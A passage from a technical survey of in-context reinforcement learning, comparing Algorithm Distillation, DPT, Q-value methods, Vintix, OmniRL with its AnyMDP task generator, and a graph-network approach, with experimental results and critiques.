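2. Train a causal transformer, in which each token can attend only to earlier tokens, on stretches of these histories that cover several episodes.
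3. Freeze the transformer and let it act in a new task. Its context starts empty and then holds the most recent transitions, including those from earlier episodes.

Let $a_{n,t}$ be the action that the source agent took at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_{n,t}$ its observation at that step, and $H_{n,t}$ its history before then. The training loss adds up over all tasks and steps:

$$L_{\text{AD}} = \sum_{n,\,t} -\log P_\theta\big(a_{n,t} \mid H_{n,t},\, o_{n,t}\big)$$

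Algorithm Distillation trains the transformer with the same kind of loss as a language model, but applies it only to action predictions. Rewards are inputs, and the loss does not favour actions that lead to higher rewards. Training the transformer is therefore ordinary supervised learning, without Bellman targets or policy gradients. The difficulties of deep RL remain in the first stage, which requires tuning the source algorithm and running it thousands of times.

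### Copying a learner and copying an expert

Suppose a source agent has two levers, and over five episodes it pulls the better one with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The transformer has to predict its actions in the fifth episode. If it predicts the average of the first four episodes, 0.65, its expected loss per action is 0.49. If it predicts 0.8, as in the fourth episode, the loss is 0.36. The loss is lowest, at 0.33, if it predicts 0.9, which is a better policy than any in its context.

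Predicting the agent's actions accurately also requires the rewards. After the first episode, the agent has pulled both levers about equally often, so only the rewards indicate which one it will favour in the second. When the frozen transformer chooses the actions, it applies the same rule to its own history. It predicts actions that are slightly better than those in its context. These actions are then added to the context, so the next prediction is better still.

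An expert's record lacks this information because the expert pulls the better lever every time. A transformer can predict the expert's actions perfectly by copying the previous one and ignoring the reward. In a new task, the transformer's first pull is a guess, and if the guess is wrong it may repeat the mistake forever. Laskin and colleagues used a transformer trained on expert records, called Expert Distillation, as a baseline. It had the same architecture and multi-episode context as AD, so any advantage of AD had to come from the learning progress in its data.

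### Bandits, dark rooms and a water maze

The first test was the bandit experiment, in which each bandit had 10 levers and allowed 100 pulls. Odd-numbered levers gave the high rewards in 95% of the training cases, and even-numbered levers did in 95% of the test cases. The source algorithm was UCB, which needs no neural network. AD and RL² both learned bandits like those in training, but on the reversed ones AD did better than RL² and nearly as well as UCB. Expert Distillation did poorly on both kinds.

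The other tests hide a goal that the agent can only find by trial and error.

| Task | Observation | Reward | Source histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, 9×9 | Own coordinates | 1 for every step on the goal | 2,000 from A3C |
| Dark Room (Hard), 17×17 | Own coordinates | 1, once, for reaching the goal | 2,000 from A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door, 9×9 | Own coordinates | 1 for an invisible key, then 1 for an invisible door | 2,000 from A3C |
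| Watermaze | First-person images of 72×96 pixels | 1 for reaching a hidden platform | 4,000 from DQN |

An episode in the smaller Dark Room lasts 20 steps, enough to visit about a quarter of the 81 squares, so the agent has to combine information from several episodes. AD improved across episodes in all four tasks. It matched the final performance of RL² in the three dark tasks and came within 13% of it in Watermaze, although RL² had trained for a billion steps of direct interaction. Expert Distillation stayed flat or got worse in every task except Key-to-Door, where it improved slightly. Each Key-to-Door episode starts on a random square, so the agent sometimes started close to the key.

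These results show that AD can work with sparse rewards and with images. In the hard Dark Room, almost every reward in the history is zero, yet AD found the goals and returned to them. But the source agents had already solved the training tasks, so AD learned how to search from histories that contained many successes. The experiments don't show that AD would help in a task family where no source algorithm ever finds the reward.

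Key-to-Door is the best test of generalisation because the key and the door can each be on any of 81 squares, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of these, and AD was nearly optimal on tasks that were mostly new to it. In-context learning depended heavily on the number of training tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in context, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best were trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

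When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length in a dark grid task, in-context learning first appeared with a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four. With a shorter context, the model cannot compare one episode with the next. Computation grows with the square of the context length, and an Atari game can last thousands of steps, so AD is limited to tasks with short episodes. Laskin and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

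The context can also start with another agent's experience. In Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues filled it with episodes from different stages of a source agent's training. Expert Distillation roughly maintained the performance of the starting policy, while AD improved every starting policy until it was nearly optimal, and did so faster when the starting policy was better.

### Learning faster than the source algorithm

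AD needed far fewer steps to learn a new task than the algorithms that produced its data. Part of the reason is that A3C ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately. The copies shared what they learned, so each history shows progress that drew on the experience of all 100. The transformer learned to improve at that pace from its own experience alone. It could do this because it had already been trained on the task family, while each source agent started from scratch.

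AD also learns faster when its training histories are thinned. In another experiment, a single A3C agent practised each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes, and Laskin and colleagues kept every tenth episode. This made the improvement between neighbouring episodes about ten times as large, and AD learned new tasks much faster than A3C had. In the main experiments, the source agents still finished with slightly higher performance than AD. The comparison of learning speed also leaves out the episodes used to generate the training data, about 4.1 million in the single-agent experiment.

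### Imitating a learner with noise

Training thousands of RL agents just to record their progress takes a lot of compute. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduces AD-ε, which instead starts from one finished policy per task. At each step, a random action replaces the policy's action with probability $\varepsilon$, which falls gradually from 1 to 0. The resulting record progresses from random to competent behaviour, like a real learning history. A transformer trained on such records learned new tasks in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

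Zisman and colleagues then stopped the decline of $\varepsilon$ early, so that even the best behaviour in the data was mediocre. The transformer far outperformed that behaviour, with a return of 14.08 against 6.36 in Dark Room and 1.74 against 1.0 in Key-to-Door. Improving on the data was fairly easy in these two tasks, because the underlying policy had access to the goal's location and its mistakes were purely random. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it takes the right action 60% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, so a model that picks the most probable action recovers the perfect policy. Data from a policy that is consistently wrong would be a harder test.

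Even with random mistakes, the transformer learned to find the key but not the door when the best behaviour in the Key-to-Door data reached only 15% of the maximum return. The data seldom showed the door being found. Spreading the artificial progress over 2,000 episodes per task worked best. With 200 episodes, the records contained too little exploration, and with 10,000, the improvement was probably too gradual to notice within one context.

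Noise may be a poor substitute for real learning in more complicated tasks. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared AD with AD-ε on Minigrid, a set of grid puzzles with walls, doors and keys. On one type of wall-crossing puzzle, AD had an average return of 0.93 and AD-ε only 0.15. On puzzles that involve unlocking a blocked door, the averages were 0.91 and 0.22.

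### Predicting the best action

AD imitates how its source learns, including the slow parts. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), predicts the best action directly. Each training example has a context $D$ of transitions from one task, a query state $s$ from the same task and the optimal action $a^\star$ in that state. The loss is

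$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P_\theta\big(a_i^\star \mid s_i,\, D_i\big)$$

DPT doesn't need learning histories because the transitions in its context can be random and in any order. When the context contains little information, many tasks are consistent with it, and the model minimizes its loss by spreading probability over the best actions in all of them. An agent that samples from this distribution explores at first, then explores less as evidence accumulates. OmniRL's decoupled policy distillation also separates the actions in the context from the actions used as labels.

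DPT's training labels require knowing the optimal actions. The DPT paper reports only a slight loss in performance when the labels come from another trained RL agent, but this again requires training an agent for each task. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) analyses AD and DPT in one mathematical framework, which also covers a variant that estimates the optimal action from the whole recorded trajectory.

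Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, do without optimal labels. Their Decision Importance Transformer imitates the actions in ordinary records but gives the better ones more weight. One transformer estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$ of each recorded action, and a second trains on the weighted loss

$$-\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\eta\big)\, \log P_\theta(a \mid s, D)$$

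With $\eta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of −1. A larger $\eta$ keeps the result closer to the recorded behaviour. In many of the tests, this method performed about as well as DPT. But weighting can only favour recorded actions, so it can't supply the right action for a state if the records never contain it there. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses Q-values as training targets to address the same problem.

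### Adding Q-values to the transformer

Imitation, weighted or not, copies recorded actions one at a time, whereas Bellman targets can pass the value of a success in one record back to states in another. In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) added such RL objectives to the training of in-context agents. On more than 150 datasets from grid worlds and simulated robots, these agents did about 30% better than AD on average. They scored twice as high as AD on XLand-MiniGrid, a large family of grid puzzles with hidden rules. Deliberately cautious value estimates improved results further in almost every setting.

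*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one transformer with three outputs: a policy, a Q-value for each action and a value $V$ for each state. The Bellman target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, which avoids taking a maximum over actions that the data may not contain. To make $V$ reflect good actions rather than average ones, the method fits it with a squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If two recorded actions have Q-values of 0 and 10 and occur equally often, an ordinary squared error gives $V = 5$. A weight of 0.9 on underestimates and 0.1 on overestimates gives $V = 9$. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighted by their advantage. The paper reports consistent gains over earlier methods, especially on suboptimal data. The drawback is that training depends on bootstrapped targets, which AD avoids.

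Zhang and colleagues use values differently, to stabilize an agent's performance while it learns a new task. They observed that AD's returns sometimes drop sharply between episodes. Their transformer predicts its expected return at each step and adds the prediction to the context, where it can inform later decisions. On two types of wall-crossing puzzle, this raised the average return from 0.929 to 0.945 and from 0.865 to 0.902. Both gains are smaller than the variation between individual puzzles.

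### New sets of actions

AD's final layer has one output per action, so a trained model can't accept a larger set of actions. Even reordering the same actions hurts its performance, because it has learned a fixed meaning for each output. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues tried shuffling the actions during AD's training, but this didn't help (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, 2023).

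Headless-AD addresses this problem by removing the final layer. At every training step, each action gets a new random vector at right angles to all the others. The context begins with a list of these vectors, the model outputs a vector, and the agent chooses an action whose vector is similar to it. Since the vectors keep changing, the model can learn what an action does only from its effects in the context.

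Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on bandits with 4 to 20 levers and tested it on up to 50. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is Thompson sampling, it scored 0.97 with 20 levers and 1.02 with 50. Without the list of actions at the start, the 50-lever score fell to 0.55. In a version of Dark Room where each action is a sequence of three moves, it trained on 50 of the 125 possible sequences and also worked with the other 75. The method still needs a finite list of actions, and the list can't have more actions than the vectors have dimensions, because an $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ directions that are all at right angles to each other.

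### Larger families of tasks

The dark rooms differ only in where the goals are. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman et al., 2024) presents a much more varied dataset built from XLand-MiniGrid, with learning histories for 28,876 tasks and more than 100 billion transitions. Each task has a hidden goal and up to nine hidden rules, such as one that turns two objects into a third when the agent puts them side by side. Collecting the data took 50,000 GPU-hours.

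AD learned in context here too, but not well. Over 500 episodes on 1,024 new tasks, its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4, while the source agents had finished their own tasks at 0.89 on average. AD also struggled with the more complex training tasks, so the problem was not only generalisation. DPT failed even on the simplest tasks. Nikulin and colleagues attribute this to DPT shuffling its context, since the order of events matters when the agent sees only part of the grid.

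AD can only learn from exploration problems that another method has already solved. PPO, the source algorithm, never found a reward on some of the hardest tasks, so Nikulin and colleagues first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible, then hid the rules and recorded how it adapted to each task. They discarded tasks on which its final return was still below 0.3.

### Continuous control

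For robots and other machines with continuous actions, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, extended noise distillation by blending each expert action with random noise $u$:

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(s) + \varepsilon u$$

Vintix is a 300-million-parameter AD model trained on 87 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and pairs of robot hands. Starting from an empty context, it improved to nearly the level of the expert policies on the training tasks. It also handled 10% changes in gravity. It mostly failed on entirely new tasks. It reached 47% of the expert's score at unlocking a door, but did no better than random at picking objects from a bin and worse than random at a two-handed kettle task.

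*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), the newest large model, uses DPT instead of AD. It has 928 million parameters and was trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, with another 46 held out for testing. Vintix minimised the squared error of a single predicted action, which goes wrong when there are several good choices. If half the experts steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which leads straight into the obstacle. Vintix II instead starts from a random vector and moves it in small steps towards an action, along directions it learned in training, so different starting vectors can lead to different good actions.

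With 2,500 transitions from an expert in its context, Vintix II reached 102% of the expert's score on new driving tasks, 100% on a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% on two sets of building-energy tasks. It beat the original Vintix by 63% on new robot-arm tasks and by 17% on new two-handed ones. This is a large advance, but because the context came from an expert, these scores measure imitation more than learning from reward.

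The results with an empty context are closer to in-context RL. Vintix II did about as well without demonstrations as with them in eight of the ten domains, but it did worse on the robot-arm and two-handed tasks. In several domains it performed at nearly expert level from the first episode on the training tasks, and in most domains longer demonstrations made little difference on the new ones. Where new tasks closely resemble the old, training may already have supplied most of what the model needs, leaving little to learn in context. The robot-arm and two-handed tasks require more discovery, and Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that exploration in new tasks remains limited. Vintix II also can't be used in an entirely new domain, because it needs a separately trained input and output network for each format of observations and actions.

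## OmniRL: training on randomly generated decision problems

People designed the task families that Algorithm Distillation learned from, and even Vintix mostly failed on entirely new tasks. OmniRL is an in-context RL model trained instead on random tasks with no common theme. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) wrote a program called AnyMDP that generates random MDPs, and trained a network on hundreds of thousands of them. They published the first version, *OmniRL*, in February 2025 and a revised version, *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, at NeurIPS later that year.

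### How AnyMDP generates tasks

Filling in the transition probabilities and rewards with random numbers usually gives an easy task, because an agent that acts at random soon comes across the best states. In many real tasks, the chance of reaching the goal by luck shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. AnyMDP builds this property in by ranking the states from $s_1$ to $s_n$ and letting episodes start only near the bottom. If the task has a goal, it is the top state. Let $\hat P(s_j \mid s_i)$ be the probability of moving from $s_i$ to $s_j$ when the agent picks its action uniformly at random. Every task must then meet these conditions:

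- **Band:** one step can take the agent at most $b_-$ places down the ranking or $b_+$ places up, so $\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = 0$ unless $i - b_- \le j \le i + b_+$.
- **Drift:** a random action moves the agent down with probability greater than $\eta$ (except near the bottom) and up with probability greater than a small number $\epsilon$ (except at the top).
- **Value:** under the best policy, the top state is worth more than any starting state by at least a margin $\kappa$.

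The generator also shuffles the state numbers, so an agent can't read a state's rank from its number.

For example, suppose a random action moves the agent one place up with probability 0.2 and one place down with probability 0.8. In the long run, the agent crosses between two neighbouring states equally often in each direction, so it spends a quarter as much time in the higher state as in the lower one. It spends $(1/4)^{10}$, or about a millionth, as much time in a state ten places above the lower one.

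Wang and colleagues prove a general version. Let $p(s_j)$ be the share of time that a random agent spends in $s_j$ in the long run, let $b_0$ be the highest rank at which an episode can start, and let $b = \max(b_-, b_0) + b_+$. If $\eta > 1-\delta$ for some $\delta$ between 0 and $1/(b_+ + 1)$, then for every $j > b$

$$C_1\, \epsilon^{\,j-b} \;<\; p(s_j) \;<\; C_2\, (1-\delta)^{\,j-b}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants. The upper bound makes high states exponentially rare, and the lower bound keeps them reachable. The condition on $\eta$ means that a random agent drifts downwards even if every upward move covers $b_+$ places and every downward move only one.

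The generated tasks don't have to meet this condition. Wang and colleagues found that $\eta > 0.5$ and $b_+ \le n/4$ were enough in practice, but with 128 states and $b_+ = 32$ the theorem requires $\eta$ to be above 0.97. Their measurements of exponential decay in samples of 64 generated tasks are therefore better evidence for it than the theorem.

A competent agent can climb because the actions differ. The generator gives each action in each state its own target position within the band and shifts probability towards it. The average reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ has several parts:

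$$r^{s}(s') + r^{sa}(s,a) + v(s) - v(s')$$

The first part never decreases as the rank of $s'$ increases, and the second is a random penalty or bonus for the action. The last two terms, which use a random number $v$ for each state, cancel along a route except at its two ends, so they make individual rewards misleading while barely changing which route is best. AnyMDP computes the optimal policy by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to the known probabilities and rewards. It discards the task if the top state isn't valuable enough or if the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in a few states.

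The main alternative to AnyMDP is Garnet, an older generator in which each action leads to a few randomly chosen states. Garnet tasks have no terminal states, and a random agent visits their states much more evenly than those of AnyMDP tasks. Garnet tasks are also easier. On tasks with 64 states and 5 actions, tabular Q-learning reached 98.7% of optimal performance on Garnet and PPO 98.1%, compared with 83.7% and 58.3% on AnyMDP. OmniRL also transferred better from AnyMDP to Garnet than in the other direction, scoring 80.4% on Garnet tasks after training on AnyMDP but 47.1% on AnyMDP tasks after training on Garnet.

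### Decoupled policy distillation

A model trained by imitation can become less reliable when it starts to act, because its context then comes from its own actions instead of those of recorded agents. Suppose a model that imitates an expert makes a mistake on 1% of steps. After 100 steps, it has made at least one mistake in 63% of episodes. The context in those episodes then contains situations that are absent from the expert's records, and the model is more likely to make further mistakes in them.

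Wang and colleagues address this with decoupled policy distillation, which uses one set of policies to fill the context and another policy to supply the labels. For each task, they build a training sequence as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a behaviour policy at random. It may be optimal, short-sighted, random, an optimal policy with added noise, or an agent that is still learning.
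2. Let this policy act, and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. At every step, also record the action $a^*_t$ that the optimal policy, called the oracle, would have taken in that state.
4. Continue with new episodes until the sequence reaches its full length.

The network then learns to predict the oracle's action from the history $h_{t-1}$ and the current state:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(a^*_t \mid h_{t-1}, s_t)$$

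where $w_t$ is the weight of step $t$. When a bad policy wanders into a bad state, the label is still the best action there, so the network learns to recover from mistakes as well as to avoid them. Wang and colleagues describe earlier methods in the same terms:

| Method | Policies that fill the context | Policy that supplies the labels |
|---|---|---|
| AD | Q-learning | The same Q-learning agent |
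| AD-ε | Optimal policy with declining noise | The same noisy policy |
| DPT | Optimal, Q-learning, random | Optimal |
| OmniRL | Optimal, short-sighted, Q-learning, model-based RL, random, noisy optimal | Optimal |

OmniRL is closest to DPT, but it learns from a label at every step instead of DPT's one label per context. A sequence of 12,000 steps therefore provides 12,000 training examples in one pass.

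Mixing policies makes the context harder to interpret. An action that leads to a low reward could be a random mistake or an expert's first step towards a distant goal. Each action therefore carries a tag that identifies the kind of policy that chose it. Four of the seven tags are for oracles with different discount factors, ranging from 0, which counts only the next reward, to above 0.99. An eighth tag, "unknown", replaces the true tag on about 15% of training steps, and OmniRL attaches it to its own actions when it learns a new task.

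Wang and colleagues trained all four on smaller datasets and compared them on 32 new AnyMDP tasks with 16 states. The agents started with an empty context, 100 episodes of imperfect demonstrations, or 100 episodes from the oracle. OmniRL did best in all three cases, and removing the tags made it clearly worse in each. In the February version, labels from policies that explore, as in AD, significantly reduced performance. OmniRL explores without such labels, for the same reason as DPT. According to *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, DPT explores about as well as hand-designed algorithms.

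The varied policies narrow the gap between training and use but do not close it, since the model's own behaviour never appears in the training contexts. The remaining gap may have affected a test on Switch2, a game in which two agents must cooperate. After expert demonstrations, OmniRL first copied the expert, then got worse as its own episodes entered the context, and later improved again. This is possibly because each episode in a training sequence used a newly drawn policy, so the network was never trained on a long run of expert episodes followed by episodes from another policy.

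### Scale and results on new tasks

The main training set has 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each, about 6 billion steps in all, from tasks with 16 to 128 states and 5 actions. Full attention over such long sequences takes too much computation, so OmniRL uses RWKV-7, an architecture that compresses the history into a memory of fixed size, as the recurrent network in RL² does. The model has about 44 million parameters. Training splits each sequence into segments of 2,000 steps and passes the memory from one segment to the next, but computes gradients only within a segment. The model's predictions got worse once a test history exceeded 80,000 steps, so Wang and colleagues added a second training stage with 12,000 sequences of 512,000 steps each.

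They then tested the frozen model on Dark Room and on tasks from Gymnasium, a standard collection of RL environments. In the table, 0% is the score from random play and 100% is the oracle's score. The step count is the number of steps each method took to get within 1% of its own best score. FrozenLake is a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, and in the slippery version two out of three moves go sideways from the chosen direction.

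| Task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 levers | 92.1% (100) | 95.6% (1,200) | 82.5% (103) |
| AnyMDP, 16 states | 92.0% (297,000) | 90.6% (476,000) | 95.3% (2,000) |
| AnyMDP, 64 states | 83.7% (1.1 million) | 58.3% (1.1 million) | 91.3% (7,700) |
| AnyMDP, 128 states | 73.2% (1.8 million) | 49.0% (1.3 million) | 80.2% (36,300) |
| CliffWalking | 100% (3,100) | 95.9% (99,300) | 100% (3,000) |
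| FrozenLake | 95.3% (23,600) | 96.8% (18,200) | 99.8% (300) |
| FrozenLake, slippery | 96.0% (208,000) | 95.6% (73,600) | 79.5% (7,700) |
| Dark Room, 10×10 | 89.0% (31,100) | 92.3% (15,700) | 91.7% (2,800) |

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe OmniRL as two orders of magnitude more sample-efficient than standard RL. That holds for AnyMDP tasks with 16 or 64 states, but the advantage is smaller on the others. In Dark Room, OmniRL needed about a sixth as many steps as PPO, and on CliffWalking it was no faster than Q-learning. On the slippery lake, it stopped improving at a much lower score than the other methods, so the step counts there aren't comparable. The comparison also leaves out the 6 billion steps of meta-training.

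Q-learning and PPO had hyperparameters tuned for each task or task family, while OmniRL's settings stayed the same. However, Wang and colleagues report that OmniRL needed suitable reward shaping to work. On CliffWalking, for instance, they set the reward to 1 for the goal, −1 for the cliff and −0.03 for any other step. Someone therefore still has to put a new task's rewards into a form OmniRL can use.

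OmniRL can also learn from poor demonstrations. On the slippery lake, Wang and colleagues filled its context with episodes from a random policy that reached the goal 1.5% of the time. OmniRL reached it in 54% of its first 20 episodes, compared with 38% for Conservative Q-Learning, a gradient method for fixed datasets. By episodes 180 to 200, Conservative Q-Learning was ahead, with a success rate of 72% compared with OmniRL's 67%.

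DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, was also tested on both versions of the lake. It saw only state numbers and rewards, and did no better than random play on either version in up to 500 episodes.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that early in-context agents only recognised which training task a new task resembled. To see when this happens, Wang and colleagues trained models on 128,000 sequences each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 different tasks with 16 states. They measured how much the context improved the prediction of the oracle's actions as $1 - L_t/L_0$, where $L_0$ is the loss with no context and $L_t$ is the loss after $t$ steps.

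| Training tasks | Best gain, training tasks | Best gain, new tasks | Steps to 80% gain, training tasks | Steps to 80% gain, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81.0% | 17.9% | 880 | Not reached |
| 1,000 | Over 65.4% | 38.0% | Not reached | Not reached |
| 10,000 | At least 86.6% | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.5% | At least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

The model trained on 100 tasks needed only 880 steps to adapt to a task it had been trained on, but it gained little from context on new tasks. With 10,000 training tasks, context helped almost as much on new tasks as on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that at least 10,000 tasks are necessary to move from recognising tasks to learning them.

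The adaptation times suggest a more gradual change. The model trained on 10,000 tasks adapted to familiar ones in about 60% of the steps it needed for new ones, so it was probably still recognising some of them. Only the model trained on 128,000 tasks took equally long on both. The tests place the threshold only between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks, since no number in between was tried, and the paper predicts that larger tasks will require more variety.

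The models differed in how often they saw each task, as well as in the number of tasks. Because the amount of data was fixed, each task appeared in 1,280 sequences when there were 100 tasks, but in only one when there were 128,000. Repetition encourages memorising, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of variety. Longer training made the memorising worse. The model trained on 1,000 tasks did best on new tasks after 14,000 iterations and then deteriorated, while it kept improving on the tasks it had seen.

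How well an agent handles new tasks also depends on which features of the training tasks vary. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an RL² agent on coloured grids and varied the number of layouts and the number of reward functions separately. Increasing either helped, but the agent did as well on new tasks as on its training tasks only after training on a diverse mixture of both. AnyMDP randomises both transitions and rewards.

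The broader model also adapts more slowly. Increasing the number of training tasks from 10,000 to 128,000 raised the time to an 80% gain from 2,400 to 5,200 steps on familiar tasks and from 3,900 to 5,100 on new ones. This is expected because a model with fewer built-in assumptions about a task needs more evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should judge in-context learners by their final performance over a long context instead of by their first few episodes. That makes sense for measuring generality. For a physical robot, though, the first thousand steps may matter most, and a narrower model trained on similar tasks could be the better choice.

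### What discretisation costs

OmniRL identifies each state by one of at most 128 numbers and can choose among at most 5 actions. To run it on Pendulum, where a motor must swing a rod upright and keep it there, Wang and colleagues divided the rod's angle into 12 classes and its speed into 5, giving 60 states.

If the classes are equally wide, each angle class covers 30 degrees and the middle speed class runs from −1.6 to 1.6 radians per second. OmniRL therefore can't tell from one observation whether a slow rod is swinging left or right. The same action in the same numbered state can have opposite results, depending on information the grid has removed. This means the discretised task is no longer an exact MDP, although the recent history can restore some of the missing information.

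OmniRL scored 91.8% on Pendulum with gravity at about half its normal strength, but only 73.4% with normal gravity. PPO reached 98.3% on the same discretised task, so the grid can't fully explain OmniRL's lower score. Wang and colleagues suggest that random exploration is unlikely to swing the rod up when gravity is strong. They give no results with exact observations, so the grid's full effect on the scores is unknown.

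Tasks with more variables barely fit into 128 states. A grid that size allows 11 classes per variable for two variables, but only 3 for CartPole's four variables and 2 for Acrobot's six. The limit on actions is even tighter. A robot arm with seven joints has 128 possible actions even if each joint can only turn one way or the other. As with one-hot encoding, OmniRL also cannot directly apply what it learns in one cell to the neighbouring cell.

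Schiff and colleagues present OmniRL's restriction to discrete environments as a reason to prefer ICR-RL. ICR-RL accepts continuous states but, like OmniRL, needs a finite list of actions.

Both versions of the OmniRL paper use only discrete tasks, and the revised version still lists continuous spaces as an unsolved problem. The team's software package, *Xenoverse* on PyPI, now includes AnyMDPv2, which generates random MDPs with continuous spaces. In *Learning In-Context Decision Making with Synthetic MDPs*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already trained in-context agents on eight families of random processes, including continuous and mixed MDPs. Those agents performed comparably to agents trained on data from real environments.

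*Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work on robots, but only a partial successor. It trained a transformer on random MDPs, contextual bandits and linear systems, whose states change smoothly over time. Given a context of states and actions, the model predicted the actions of real robots that were not in its training data. The study sorted the continuous actions into 64 classes, and the model predicted the right class 16.6% of the time, against 1.6% for guessing and 3.9% for a model trained on TabPFN's synthetic tables.

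The linear systems alone did as well on real robots as all three kinds of data together. Random MDPs alone transferred less well and did worse than the synthetic tables on at least one measure. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues infer that smooth change over time transfers to robots better than long-term planning does. This suggests that making AnyMDP's states continuous would be more useful for robotics than generating more discrete tasks. But their model only predicts what a recorded robot did next, and it receives no rewards, so it can't find a better action.

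Dong and colleagues train on continuous control with rewards, but only within narrow families of tasks. In one family, a simulated cheetah has to run at a given speed, with 35 speeds for training and 5 for testing. No system covered here combines OmniRL's variety of tasks with continuous actions and learning from reward.

### Replacing the history with a table

OmniRL's network has to work out for itself what to remember from a long history. In a finite MDP, there is an exact answer. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, point out that the order of past transitions doesn't matter, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent can therefore replace its history with one row for each pair of state and action:

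$$Z_{(s,a)} = \big(N(s,a),\ \hat r(s,a),\ \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, $\hat r$ is the average reward, and $\hat P$ lists the fraction of attempts that led to each next state. For example, suppose the agent has gone right from state 3 four times. It reached state 4 three times and slipped back to state 2 once, and it received a reward of 1 on one of the four attempts. The row contains a count of 4, an average reward of 0.25, and frequencies of 0.75 for state 4 and 0.25 for state 2.

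With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the table has $|S||A|$ rows and $|S|+2$ columns. For a lake with 16 squares and 4 actions, it holds 1,152 numbers regardless of how many steps the agent has taken, so the agent never has to drop old transitions. RL³ also gives its network a fixed-size summary, but a separate program computes the Q-values in it, whereas Zighem and Vie leave the planning to the network.

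They use a graph attention network, which treats states as points and actions as links between them. For each action, the network averages information from the possible next states, giving each next state $s'$ a weight proportional to

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\; e^{c(s')}$$

where $c(s')$ is a score that the network computes. If all the scores are equal, this is the same average over next states as in the Bellman equation. The network applies the layer 20 times with the same weights, and each pass carries information one step further back from a reward, like one iteration of FQI in the corridor.

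Zighem and Vie train their network on random MDPs with 2 to 32 states and 2 to 4 actions, laid out as chains, grids, meshes or random graphs. For each MDP, they compute the optimal Q-values, simulate limited exploration to fill the table, and train the network to output a slightly softened version of the optimal policy. AnyMDP and the work of Kumar and colleagues both treat the design of the task distribution as a primary objective, although Zighem and Vie write that no in-context RL work does.

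They tested the frozen network against Q-learning and UCB-VI, which plans with the same statistics but adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The table gives the median number of episodes to converge over 12 runs.

| Task | Graph network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 3×3 | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| GridWorld, 5×5 | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake, 4×4 | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

UCB-VI is a more informative comparison than Q-learning because it keeps a model of the transitions. Compared with UCB-VI, the benefit of pre-training is a factor of about 9 on the larger grid and 1.7 on the lake. The training layouts also included grids, so the GridWorld tasks were new but of a familiar kind. Zighem and Vie ran UCB-VI with only one bonus size, and tuning it might have improved the results. When they varied the corresponding penalty in VI-LCB, a related method for fixed datasets, its performance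 on the lake changed sharply.

The result on the lake also depends on the convergence criterion, which required a policy to stay above a threshold for eight consecutive episodes. With the threshold at 95% of optimal performance, the network converged within tens of episodes. With a threshold near 100%, it would never have converged, because it settled slightly below the optimum. This lake is also less slippery than the one used to test OmniRL, so the two models' lake results aren't comparable.

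Increasing the number of passes through the layer from 20 to 24 improved performance slightly, but performance fell significantly at pass counts far from 20, so more passes don't simply let the network plan further ahead. The network also computes a new policy only once per episode, so information it gains during an episode can't affect its actions until the next one.

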